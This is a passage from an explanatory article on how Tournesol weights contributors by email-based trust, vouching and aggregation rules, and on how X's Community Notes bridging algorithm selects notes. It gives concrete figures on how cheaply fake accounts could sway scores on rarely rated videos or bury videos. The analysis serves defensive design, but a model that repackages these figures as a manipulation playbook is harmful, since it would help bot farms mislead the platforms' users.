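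These failures offer little reassurance for a site like Tournesol. A fake account on X has to interest real people, or appear to, but a fake contributor to Tournesol doesn't need to attract anyone, because its slider positions go directly into the calculation. It can also judge a hundred ordinary videos sensibly and lie about only one.

### Why a formula is not enough

Hoang and colleagues concede that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious data sources. Suppose that 100 accounts compare two videos, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The 60 could be honest people and the 40 bots, or the other way round. The data are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the data gives the same answer, and in one case that answer favours the bots.

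Following the majority works as long as honest accounts outnumber fake ones. With phone codes at 26 cents each, a small volunteer site can't count on that. It needs other information about who the contributors are, preferably information an attacker can't buy in bulk.

### Trust from emails and vouches

Tournesol starts by assigning trust based on email addresses. A contributor who confirms an address at a trusted domain, such as epfl.ch, who.int or rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders), gets a trust score of 1. Addresses at Gmail or a personal domain add no trust, because one person can create many of them.

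People without a trusted address can gain trust if other contributors vouch for them. Contributors who vouch for an account are stating that a human uses it and has no other account on the site, not that this person has good judgment.

In Tournesol's 2024 description of its software, the trust score of an account $v$ is

$$T_v=\min\left\{p_v+0.8\sum_{u}\frac{T_u}{5+n_u},\;1\right\}$$

$p_v$ is 1 if account $v$ has a trusted email address and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every account $u$ that vouches for $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of accounts that $u$ vouches for. Because trust can pass along a chain of vouches, the software starts with the email scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stabilize.

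Suppose Alice has a trusted address and vouches only for Bob. Bob has no trusted address, and no one else vouches for him. Bob's trust is 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.133. If Bob then vouches for ten fake accounts, each receives 0.8 × 0.133/15, or about 0.007. Together they have about 0.071, roughly half of Bob's trust.

Tournesol calls the 5 in the formula a "sink". Everyone automatically vouches for the sink with the strength of five ordinary vouches, and the trust that goes there disappears. Without it, Alice's vouches would divide her trust among the people she vouched for. Vouching for a second person would then halve Bob's share, and she might refuse, to protect him. With the sink, her second vouch reduces Bob's trust from 0.133 to 0.114, a loss of only 14%.

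The factor of 0.8 makes trust decay with each step away from a trusted address. The cap of 1 stops popular people from accumulating more influence than anyone else. Eight fully trusted people who each vouch only for Bob would bring him to the cap, and a ninth would add nothing.

Bob has better strategies than a single round of ten vouches. He could create 100 fakes, vouch for them all, and have every fake vouch for the other 99, so that trust circulates among them. They would end up with about 0.43 between them. But there is a limit to how far he can take this, and Tournesol's developers prove it in a theorem about their method, LipschiTrust. All of a person's vouches together can change other people's trust by at most

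$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.8}=4$$

times that person's own trust without those vouches. For Bob the limit is about 0.53, however many accounts he creates and however they vouch for one another.

The proof adds up the trust that can pass along the chain. Bob can pass on at most 0.8 of his trust by vouching for others. The accounts that receive it can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64 of Bob's trust, then 0.512, and so on, for a total of at most four times Bob's trust. LipschiTrust adapts EigenTrust, an older algorithm for file-sharing networks, and the developers say that neither EigenTrust nor its many variants guaranteed such a limit.

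Four is still a fairly generous limit. A dishonest person with a trusted email address could have nearly five times the trust of an honest one who vouches for nobody. The formula also doesn't reduce Alice's trust if Bob turns out to be a fraud, so she has little reason to check carefully.

### What strangers' judgments count for

In 2021 only verified accounts affected Tournesol's shared scores. Users asked for everybody's judgments to count, so the developers looked for a way to include untrusted accounts without letting them dominate the scores. Tournesol uses the trust scores to set each contributor's voting right, which is the weight that the person's judgment of a particular video carries in its shared score.

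For each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who has compared it. It can then add extra weight of up to 2 plus a tenth of that total, to raise the weights of the least trusted raters to a common minimum of at most 1.

If a video has 20 fully trusted raters and 100 with no trust, all judging publicly, the extra weight is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4. Each untrusted rater therefore gets 0.04, and it takes 25 of them to match one trusted person. With 1,000 untrusted raters, each would get 0.004. On the video with 100, Bob would gain almost nothing by vouching for his ten fakes, because each fake would have got about 0.04 anyway.

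Adding fake accounts therefore doesn't increase the total weight that untrusted accounts share, but it does give the attacker more of it. If 100 honest but untrusted accounts have rated the video and an attacker adds 900 bots, the bots get 90% of that weight.

The weakness lies in videos that few trusted people have rated:

| Fully trusted raters | Most weight untrusted accounts can share | Their share of all weight |
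|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 200 | 22.0 | 10% |

Two fake accounts are enough to exploit the top row, since each would have a voting right of 1. An attacker could upload a new video and have both accounts compare it with a famous lecture. They would have almost no influence on the lecture's score, but they would determine the new video's score until a trusted user rated it. The method for combining scores limits the damage. With Tournesol's published settings, a combined voting right of 2 can't lift a score above about 20 out of 100, though that is still higher than the zero of an unrated video.

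Such videos are probably common. By September 2024, Tournesol's contributors had made about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, an average of only 11 per video. One person often compares the same video several times, and popular videos receive far more comparisons than average. A site could wait to recommend a video until at least three trusted people had judged it, but this would also delay good videos that only people it doesn't yet trust had discovered.

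Tournesol halves the weight of private judgments, partly because outsiders can't check them for signs of fraud. But if all the untrusted raters of a video judge it privately, the software usually raises their minimum weight until they have used up the same extra weight. In the example with 100 strangers, the minimum would rise to 0.08, so each would still have 0.04 after halving. A group of bots that are a video's only untrusted raters can therefore hide their judgments without losing any weight, unless the group is so small that its members would otherwise have had full weight.

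Tournesol's developers tested the whole system on simulated users, including untrustworthy ones who vouched for each other and scored videos the opposite way from everyone else. When most users were trustworthy, looser limits on individual influence gave more accurate scores, so protecting against attack reduces accuracy even when nobody is attacking. The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was honest, but a real attacker would try to break that assumption.

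### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Hoang and colleagues admit that email verification excludes most potential contributors. A retired nurse with a Gmail account may be excellent at judging vaccine videos, but probably has no institutional address and may not know anyone who has one. If each person vouching for the nurse has a trusted address and has vouched for ten people, the nurse would need 19 of them to reach the full trust that a student at a listed university gets by clicking a link.

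Volunteers also maintained the list of domains by hand in 2021, adding a domain if it seemed unlikely that someone could use it to create many fake accounts. Somebody has to decide which of the world's universities, newspapers and charities are safe, and notice when one no longer is. A mistake matters because the theorem limits what each account can do with its vouches, but not how many accounts someone can create with a domain. Suppose an attacker takes over the mail server of one listed university and opens 50 accounts. Even before vouching for anyone, those accounts would have a combined weight of 50 on any video, compared with 20 for the honest raters in the earlier example.

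Stealing a single account does less harm but is easier. Experts interviewed for *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity expert insights on best practice*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, said that multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, can dramatically reduce unauthorised access. It also makes logging in slower, which is a drawback for a site already short of contributors.

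### Other ways to prove that someone is a person

Tournesol wants proof of personhood, which is evidence that a human controls an account and has no other account. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no method could provide this reliably for very large numbers of people.

Phone checks reach the most people, but attackers can defeat them too cheaply. If Tournesol gave 0.1 of trust for each verified phone number, an attacker could get the weight of one fully trusted person by buying ten American verification codes for a total of $2.60. Ten Japanese codes would cost about $49, so laws that tie SIM cards to ID do help. However, the attacker could choose a country where codes are cheap, unless Tournesol accepted only numbers from countries where they are expensive.

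Government ID is harder to fake, but an owner can still sell an account after passing the check. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account shops by the security firm DomainTools, found a Chinese-language wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that had already passed real-name verification. Requiring ID also scares away the people private judgments are supposed to protect, such as someone who wants to recommend a video criticising their government.

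Some designs try to avoid this by separating the check from the account. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and others proposed "personhood credentials". A trusted issuer would give each person one credential, and cryptography would let holders prove to a website that they had one without revealing who they were. The company World scans people's irises so that nobody enrols twice, but this requires special equipment and has led to disputes with privacy regulators. Bryan Ford suggested "pseudonym parties", where everyone in the scheme gathers at the same time and leaves with one anonymous token each. This needs neither ID nor biometrics, because nobody can be in two places at once, but everyone has to attend in person.

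These methods establish that a person enrolled, but they can't show that the same person, and not a buyer or an AI agent, is still moving the slider a year later. They are useful in practice because they make each fake account more expensive, and institutional email does this quite well for the few people who have it. The best option for Tournesol is probably to accept several kinds of proof and give less trust to the cheaper ones. The trust formula would allow this, since $p_v$ could take any value between 0 and 1.

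### Campaigns by real people

Real people also coordinate to change what others see. Readers on TikTok have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

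They use game theory to work out when this succeeds. In their model, a recommender sees only some of its users' tastes and fills in the rest from the strongest patterns. If most people like popular books and a small group likes niche ones, the small group's pattern may be too weak to register, so its members get popular books they don't want. Some of the majority can fix this by pretending to like a niche book. They have to exaggerate enough for the pattern to register, but not so much that the recommender treats them as niche readers too. When the conditions hold, the small group gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also gains, whether it cares about accuracy or engagement.

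Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again after adding invented activity to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular titles. Each of these records gained one of ten niche books, along with older books by some of the same authors. The targeted niche readers got significantly better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the researchers chose the books with full knowledge of who would like them.

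The same mathematics would work for a bot farm promoting a bad book, and the researchers note that their model could be used to study bots and coordinated negative reviews. A bot farm differs from readers who openly organise because it deceives people about who is taking part. A publicist who runs a thousand accounts makes one opinion look like a thousand, while the organised readers are real people who each have an opinion, even if their private tastes would have been more useful to a recommender.

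The readers on TikTok do mislead the algorithm in one respect, by pretending to be interested in books they might not have chosen for themselves. A platform that learns from behaviour gives them no other way to say that a book deserves more readers. Tournesol asks for that judgment directly, so they could give it truthfully.

Contributors can answer truthfully and still be unrepresentative. If a popular YouTuber asks fans to join Tournesol and they sincerely think the channel is wonderful, they have broken no rule, and those with trusted email addresses would count in full. Most would presumably sign up with Gmail, and the software would then treat a thousand real fans the same as a thousand bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that it is generally difficult to tell malicious AI coordination from a sudden burst of genuine enthusiasm. Tournesol avoids making that distinction by giving both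 groups the same small share of influence. This protects the scores, but it also means that a spontaneous movement of ordinary people can barely affect the score of a video that many trusted contributors have rated.

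## How are many people's scores combined into one?

A strict judge and a generous judge can agree about which videos are better and still give them very different scores. Suppose the generous judge scores videos A, B and C at 4, 5 and 6, and the strict judge scores B, C and D at −5, −3 and 1. If a site averages each video's scores, A gets 4, C gets 1.5, D gets 1 and B gets 0. A comes first, but the judges' combined preferences put D first and A last, because the generous judge preferred both B and C to A, and the strict judge preferred D to both B and C.

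Tournesol's contributors differ in similar ways, because of how they use the slider and which videos they choose to compare.

### Finding a common scale

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) presented Mehestan, a method named after one of Asia's earliest proto-parliaments. It finds a common scale by using the videos that two people have both scored. Suppose, for example, that half of a large group scores like the generous judge and half like the strict one.

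Mehestan first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. B and C, which both judges scored, are now 0.5 apart for the generous judge and 0.33 apart for the strict one. The generous judge's scores would have to be multiplied by 0.67 to match the strict judge's, and by 1 to match the other generous judges'. Mehestan averages these ratios over the whole group and multiplies the generous judge's scores by the result, 0.83. The strict judge's multiplier is 1.25, so B and C are now 0.42 apart for both.

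The generous judge still places B and C 0.42 higher than the strict judge does. Mehestan averages these differences too, which moves half of the group down by 0.21 and the other half up by 0.21.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous judge, original | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Strict judge, original | – | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Generous judge, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | – |
| Strict judge, from 0 to 1 | – | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
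| Generous judge, final | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.63 | – |
| Strict judge, final | – | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1.46 |

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 would not have been enough. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods that adjust each person's scores in isolation can't reliably recover even a unanimous opinion when people have scored different videos.

Mehestan does recover a unanimous opinion, under two conditions. Any two voters must share at least one pair of videos that each of them scored differently, and every video must have more than $N_0$ voters, where

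$$N_0=\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two videos}}{\text{smallest gap between two videos}}\right)^2$$

$L$ limits one person's influence, and the researchers set it at 0.1 in their tests. In the example, the largest gap is four times the smallest, so each video would need more than 1,280 voters. Mehestan may work well with far fewer voters than the formula requires, but the theorem doesn't cover a site like Tournesol, which has about 11 comparisons per video.

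Mehestan also needs a lot of computation, since it may have to check every pair of videos for every pair of voters. Tournesol therefore aligns up to 100 of its most active trusted contributors with one another and then fits everybody else to them. With 10,000 contributors, this would reduce the number of pairs of people from about 50 million to about one million. This method also stops newly created accounts from shifting the common scale. But at most 100 very active users then set the scale for everyone, and the software has no basis for aligning someone who has scored none of the videos they scored.

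### People mostly rate good videos

Contributors choose which videos to watch and compare, and they mostly choose ones they expect to be good, so a video with an average score on Tournesol is fairly good. Tournesol keeps a video's score close to zero until several people have judged it. If zero meant "average for Tournesol", a video that nobody had seen would therefore rank above nearly half of the videos that volunteers had recommended.

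Tournesol corrects for this by moving the zero point down. By default, it subtracts the same amount from everyone's scores so that only about 15% of the scores fall below zero. This doesn't change the order of anyone's videos, but it assumes that most of what people rate deserves a positive score. That assumption would be wrong if many contributors used the site mainly to warn others about bad videos.

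### Why a median resists exaggeration

Once the scores share a scale, they can be combined by taking the mean or the median, which is the middle score. A single extreme score can change the mean much more than the median. If three people give a video 2, 3 and 4, and the third person changes the 4 to 40, the mean rises from 3 to 15 while the median stays at 3.

Each contributor in effect pulls the shared score towards their own. With the mean, people pull harder the further away they are, so exaggerating gives them more influence. With the median, everyone pulls equally hard at any distance, and the score settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

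A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their judgment. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median has this property when people vote on a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own judgment. Groups can't gain by coordinating false reports either. For example, if somebody believes a video deserves 4 and the median is 3, reporting 40 instead of 4 leaves the median at 3, and reporting 2 could only move it further from 4.

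With an even number of voters, people often take the midpoint of the two middle scores, and this breaks the guarantee that no voter can gain by misreporting. If two voters want 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first can get 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's solution was to add an imaginary voter with a fixed score.

The median is strategyproof for voters who want each score to be accurate, but a fan or a campaigner may only want one video to rank above another. Someone who thinks video A deserves 2 and video B deserves 1.8, but cares mostly about A ranking above B, has a reason to give B a terrible score.

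### Votes on several things at once

Combining votes is harder when people vote on several numbers together, for example on how reliable and how entertaining a video is. The geometric median extends the median naturally to this case. It is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's preferred point. Each voter still pulls on the result with one unit of force, and no minority can move it wherever it likes, but voters can now also choose the direction of their pull.

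El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters in which one voter ends up about 15% further from their preferred result by telling the truth than by lying. They also prove that no limit on the gain from lying holds for every arrangement of voters.

They also prove a more reassuring result for very large electorates whose members' opinions come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. The possible gain then has a limit that depends on how much more easily the outcome moves in some directions than in others. If it moves equally easily in all directions, the limit is zero. If it moves four times as easily in the most movable direction as in the least, the limit is between 25% and 300%.

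Voters can shift the combined result most easily on the issues that divide people most, so a strategic voter exaggerates on those issues and neglects the rest. Other voters then have more reason to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could become a vicious cycle that ends with everybody voting only on the most polarised issue. They propose reducing each voter's pull on polarised issues, but don't settle how to find the right adjustment in general.

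Tournesol avoids this problem by combining the scores for each video and each criterion separately. Taking a separate median for each number is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups. It can give odd results when the numbers have to add up to a fixed total. If three people each want to spend an entire budget on a different project, every project's median is zero and none gets funded. Video scores don't have to add up to anything, so this matters little for Tournesol.

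The guarantee still doesn't extend to Tournesol as a whole, because contributors report comparisons instead of scores. This can give them a reason to exaggerate, as the earlier example with three videos showed. Everyone's scores also influence the common scale. Allouah and colleagues list the strategyproofness of their complete method as an open question.

### A limit on each person's influence

When few people have scored a video, one person's score can strongly affect its median. If only one person has scored it, and gave it 40, its median is 40.

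Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a different guarantee, called Lipschitz resilience. A voting method is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one person's judgments changes each video's score by at most $L$, whatever the others report. Ten dishonest people can then move a score by at most $10L$. Hoang and colleagues want this limit to hold for each human, even one who uses several accounts, so Tournesol also needs voting rights.

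Neither the mean nor the median has this property. Allouah and colleagues obtain it by adding a spring that pulls the score towards zero. If $x_n$ is person $n$'s score for a video and $w_n$ is that person's voting right, the shared score is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n w_n\,|z-x_n|$$

A person with a full voting right pulls with one unit of force, and each unit can stretch the spring by at most $L$. Tournesol sets $L$ at 0.1, so that person can move a score by at most 0.1 at this step, or about 10 points near the middle of the site's scale from −100 to 100.

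This keeps a video's shared score close to zero until many people have rated it. Three people who give a video 2, 3 and 4 would produce a score of 0.3, because together they pull up with only three units of force. If equal numbers of people gave it 2, 3 and 4, it would take 90 people in total to bring the score up to 3. The spring gives nobody a new reason to exaggerate, because each person still pulls equally hard no matter how far the shared score is from their own.

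Mehestan must also protect the common scale, because an attacker who can't move a score directly might stretch everyone else's scores instead. When few people supply ratios, it pulls outlying ratios toward the middle. As more people take part, it widens the permitted range until it takes the ordinary mean.

### Tests with simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. All the honest voters had the same underlying opinions, but each reported them on a randomly chosen scale and scored only some of the items. To imitate people who avoid certain kinds of content, the researchers also deleted scores for the best fifth of the items from half the voters, and scores for the worst fifth from the other half. They then measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true opinions.

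Taking the median of the raw scores did badly throughout. Mehestan recovered the true scores well once voters had scored enough items. When they had scored very few, a simpler method, which rescaled each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the median, did better because too few people had scored the same items for Mehestan to work well. Tournesol is probably closer to this second case for most contributors, though less so for the 100 who set the scale.

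In another test, honest voters scored about 8% of the items, while malicious voters gave identical random scores to all of them. This is a severe attack because if 10% of the 150 voters were malicious, they would supply about 58% of all the scores. Mehestan did poorly with no limit on influence and considerably better with $L$ at 0.1. Without attackers, the limit slightly reduced its accuracy.

The simulation of Tournesol's whole system showed a similar trade-off. This should be expected from $N_0$, since halving each person's influence doubles the number of people the guarantee requires. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid it. Tournesol publishes the commands for its own simulations, so others can rerun them with different limits.

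The main gap in Allouah and colleagues' tests is that the honest voters shared the same opinions and differed only in how they used the scale. The researchers suspect that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover an opinion shared by only a majority of active voters. On a site about politics, vaccines and religion, voters will rarely agree more widely than that.

### Favouring consensus

When people disagree about a video, Tournesol aims for a shared score at the 20% quantile, which has about a fifth of the voting weight below it, rather than at the median, which has half. It does this to favour videos that nearly everyone considers worth recommending.

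Suppose 60% of contributors give video A +3 and 40% give it −1, while everyone gives video B +1:

| Rule | Video A | Video B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1 | A |
| Median | 3 | 1 | A |
| 20% quantile | −1 | 1 | B |

To get this result, Tournesol makes some people pull harder than others. The standard condition for a quantile $\alpha$, as set out in OpenDP's *fn make_quantile_score_candidates*, part of the documentation for a privacy software library, is

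$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{number below}=\alpha\times\text{number above}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, each individual score below the shared score must have four times the weight of each one above it. The equation for this step in Tournesol's 2024 description of its software appears to swap the two weights. Read literally, it would select the 80% quantile and reward divisive videos, the opposite of what the designers wanted.

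The stronger pull can be at most one unit if one voting right is to move a score by no more than 0.1, so the weaker pull can be at most a quarter of a unit. With those values, a fully trusted contributor could lower a score by up to 0.1 but raise it by only 0.025. Ten such contributors, split as in the example, would put A at −0.25 and B at 0.25. With 40 contributors, the scores would reach −1 and 1, as in the table.

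### What happens to good but divisive videos

If B replaces A, 60% of the contributors score the result two points lower and the other 40% score it two points higher, so the average falls by 0.4. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on why the minority scored the video −1. If they think it could lead viewers to refuse a safe vaccine, a cautious site has good reason to give their judgment extra weight, particularly when deciding what to show to strangers. If they merely dislike the presenter, the site would give up a valuable video for very little benefit.

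The rule treats these cases alike. It also treats a false claim that experts reject the same as an accurate investigation that embarrasses a political party with 30% of the vote, because both have many supporters and a substantial minority of opponents. A site that always prefers videos like B will tend to recommend pleasant explanations of uncontroversial subjects, but some of the most important things people could learn are controversial.

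The score also drops sharply when the share of contributors who object to a video passes about 20%. Suppose 1,000 fully trusted contributors each give a video either +3 or −1, with the pulls described above. If 190 of them give −1, the video's score is 1.25. If 210 do, its score is −1, although the mean only falls from 2.24 to 2.16.

The low quantile also makes it easier to bury videos. With a median, opponents need more than half of the voting weight to push a popular video's score below zero, but with the 20% quantile they need only a little over a fifth. Under Tournesol's rule for extra weight, untrusted accounts can hold more than a fifth of the weight if a video has 13 or fewer fully trusted raters, but they can hold a majority only if it has two or fewer. A setting meant to protect minorities therefore also helps bot farms suppress videos, though it makes promoting a bad video much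 harder.

Bridging-based ranking measures consensus differently, by whether a video's supporters usually disagree with each other. The quantile doesn't depend on who the objectors are, so objections from a fifth of the contributors count the same whether those contributors are scattered across every political camp or all belong to one party.

Another possibility is to keep more than one score. Preferences often cluster, as when an electorate splits into factions, so *Consensus Ranking Distribution as Ranking Quantization* (Benedetti, Clémençon and Irurozki, 2026) uses a method called k-medians to summarise the voters with several central rankings. In the example, this would still show that a large group loved A and a smaller group disliked it. A recommender would still have to choose which video to put at the top of a page that everyone sees, but it could use the 20% quantile there and the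 median for people who search for the subject.

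## How does Community Notes find agreement between opposed groups?

Community Notes, a feature of X, is the largest working system in which users' explicit judgments determine what other users see. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, other volunteers rate those notes, and a published formula selects the ones that appear under the post. Twitter began testing it in 2021 as Birdwatch and renamed it in November 2022.

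At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) write in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that contributors tended to approve notes from their own side and reject notes from opponents, so the result could depend on which side submitted more ratings. On 28 February 2022, Twitter switched to a formula based on approval from people who usually disagree.

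### Who writes, who rates and when a note appears

Twitter announced in 2022 that contributors needed an account at least six months old, no recent rule violations and a phone number from a trusted carrier. New contributors can only rate notes until they reach a "Rating Impact" score of five, which they earn by reliably identifying which notes are helpful and which are not. They can then write notes, but can temporarily lose that right if their notes keep ending up as "not helpful".

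Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. A note's status is "needs more ratings" until the formula classifies it, and the public sees only notes with "helpful" status. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, gives the main conditions for that status: the note's helpfulness score must exceed 0.40, and at least four people on each side of the main divide must have rated it helpful. X locks a note's status after two weeks.

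X says on its help page that its staff cannot edit notes. A user whose post receives a note can ask for additional review but cannot remove the note. X also publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation. Nearly all the research below is about X because of this openness.

### Separating helpfulness from partisanship

The model predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

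$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the part of its rating that doesn't depend on who is rating, and only this part counts as helpfulness. The last term multiplies the positions of the rater and the note on an axis that runs from negative to positive. This product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

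The software places raters along an axis based on their ratings, so that people who approve of the same notes end up close together. Selvam and colleagues report that this axis typically corresponds to political orientation, although nobody labels the raters as left or right. The technique, matrix factorization, became famous through a Netflix competition to predict how people would rate films. A film service uses the whole prediction to recommend films each person will like, whereas Community Notes discards the part that depends on the person.

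Suppose the general mean is 0.1, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u=0$), and 90% of them are at +1 on the axis and 10% at −1. Note P has an intercept of 0.1 and a position of 0.6. Note Q has an intercept of 0.45 and a position of 0.05.

- P's predicted rating is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 from the majority and 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.4 from the minority, for an average of 0.68.
- Q's is 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.6 from the majority and 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.5 from the minority, for an average of 0.59.

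The formula is linear, so it can predict a value below the lowest real rating. P has the higher plain average because the majority rates it highly, but Q has the higher intercept (0.45 versus 0.1), and only Q passes the threshold of 0.40.

In practice, the software has to work backwards from the ratings to these numbers. It picks the values that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,n)}\Big[\,e_{un}^2+\lambda_f\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)+\lambda_i\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2)\Big]$$

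where $e_{un}$ is the gap between the rating a person gave and the predicted one, and the sum runs over all ratings. The first part measures the prediction errors, and the rest penalises large values, much like the prior in Tournesol's model. If the raters' positions are already known, this amounts to drawing a line through a graph with raters' positions along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The line's slope is the note's position, and its height at zero gives the intercept once the general mean has been subtracted.

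The penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. If everyone who rated it is at +1 and found it helpful, fitting a line can't separate quality from partisanship, because nobody at the other end of the scale has rated it. In Twitter's 2022 paper on the algorithm, the penalty on intercepts was five times as heavy as the one on positions. With a mean of 0.1, the software has to account for the remaining 0.9, and it incurs the smallest penalty by putting about 0.73 into the note's position and only 0.15 into its intercept. More ratings from the same side barely raise the intercept, so a thousand partisans can't get a note published by themselves.

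The rule requiring four helpful ratings from each side has a similar effect. If only 10% of a note's raters come from the smaller side, the note needs about 40 ratings to meet it, even if every rater finds the note helpful.

### Bridging as a general idea

Community Notes is an example of bridging-based ranking, which Aviv Ovadya proposed as an alternative to ranking by engagement. He developed the idea with Luke Thorburn in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They use "bridging" for any system that increases trust and understanding across divides, so ranking is only one application. There are also other ways to rank for bridging besides the matrix factorization used by Community Notes. Polis, a tool for online consultations, sorts participants into opinion groups, then multiplies the groups' levels of agreement with a statement. A statement that 90% of one group and 10% of the other accept scores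 0.09, while one that 60% of each group accepts scores 0.36.

Tournesol's 20% quantile also favours consensus, but it can give very different results. Add a third note, R, which 70% of each side rates 1 and 30% of each side rates 0. Leaving out the penalties and Tournesol's pull towards zero, the scores are:

| Note | Average | Bridging (intercept) | 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: the majority loves it, the minority hates it | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
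| Q: both sides like it moderately | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| R: 30% of each side rejects it | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |

The quantile ranks P first because only 10% of raters object to it, and the quantile ignores objections from less than a fifth of raters. Bridging ranks P last because those objectors make up one entire side of the divide. More than a fifth of raters object to R, so its quantile score drops to zero, but they are spread evenly across the divide, so bridging treats their objections as ordinary differences of opinion. The quantile is therefore better at registering scattered objections, while bridging better protects a small but distinct group, provided the software has found the line that separates that group from everyone else.

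Bertani and colleagues also looked at whether the new rule changed how people rate, comparing 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. The estimated positions of contributors and notes gradually became less sharply divided into two camps. In the network of who approved of whom, a measure of how cleanly people split into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, meaning that people rejected each other's notes more often, though less along party lines.

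This is consistent with contributors adapting to the new incentive, which a banner in the rating interface had explained to them. However, there was no control group, and the contributor population was growing, so newcomers could also explain the change. The result held among people active in both periods, so newcomers cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence that notes improved is weak. Ten evaluators judged 160 notes and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but a gap that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

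### What a note does to a post

In three surveys that Twitter reported in 2022, people who saw a note were 20–40% less likely to agree with the substance of a potentially misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. Internal data suggested that they were also 15–35% less likely to like or retweet it. But an analysis of the public rollout, first released in 2023, found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts. The likely reason, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which reviews both findings, is that the notes appeared too late.

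Both findings can be true because the first concerns people who see a note, while the second concerns all engagement with a post, much of which happens before a note exists. Later research supports this reading. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an estimate that posts with notes get nearly 50% fewer reposts and over 30% fewer replies and quotes, though the effect depends heavily on timing.

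Delay can sharply limit how many reposts a note prevents. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its displayed note, and a half-life of about six hours for reposts. If reposts decline at a steady rate, about 95% have happened after 26 hours, so a note that halves the rest prevents only roughly 2.5% of the total. A note that appeared after six hours would prevent about 25%. Actual reposting doesn't decline so smoothly, and a few very slow notes pull up the average delay, so the typical benefit is probably larger than 2.5%.

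Quicker approval would solve only part of the problem. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that the median note was written 9.7 hours after the post. By then, on the same assumption, two thirds of the reposts would already have happened. The first user comment correcting the post with reasons or evidence typically arrived within about six minutes, and it preceded the note in 99.4% of cases. Platforms could use such comments as an early warning, though someone would still have to check that they were right. X has also tried to speed up scoring. According to a public comment released by the Oversight Board (2025), the company announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays.

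Users don't seem to post misleading content less often after one of their posts receives a note. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) covers 57,935 corrections and uses as a baseline similar misleading posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The researchers matched the posts on topic, sentiment, timing and author characteristics such as follower count. Matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups, but a large deterrent effect would probably have been visible.

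### Notes nobody sees

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and given them 126.9 million ratings. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% of the notes had "helpful" status, 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Although 60% of all ratings were "helpful", most notes had either too few ratings or too little agreement between opposed groups.

Many of these notes were rightly hidden, because several people may write notes on the same post, some notes are poor, and others are attached to accurate posts. The share of posts that display a note is more informative, and it is also low. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 13.55% among posts with at least one proposed note. It also cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

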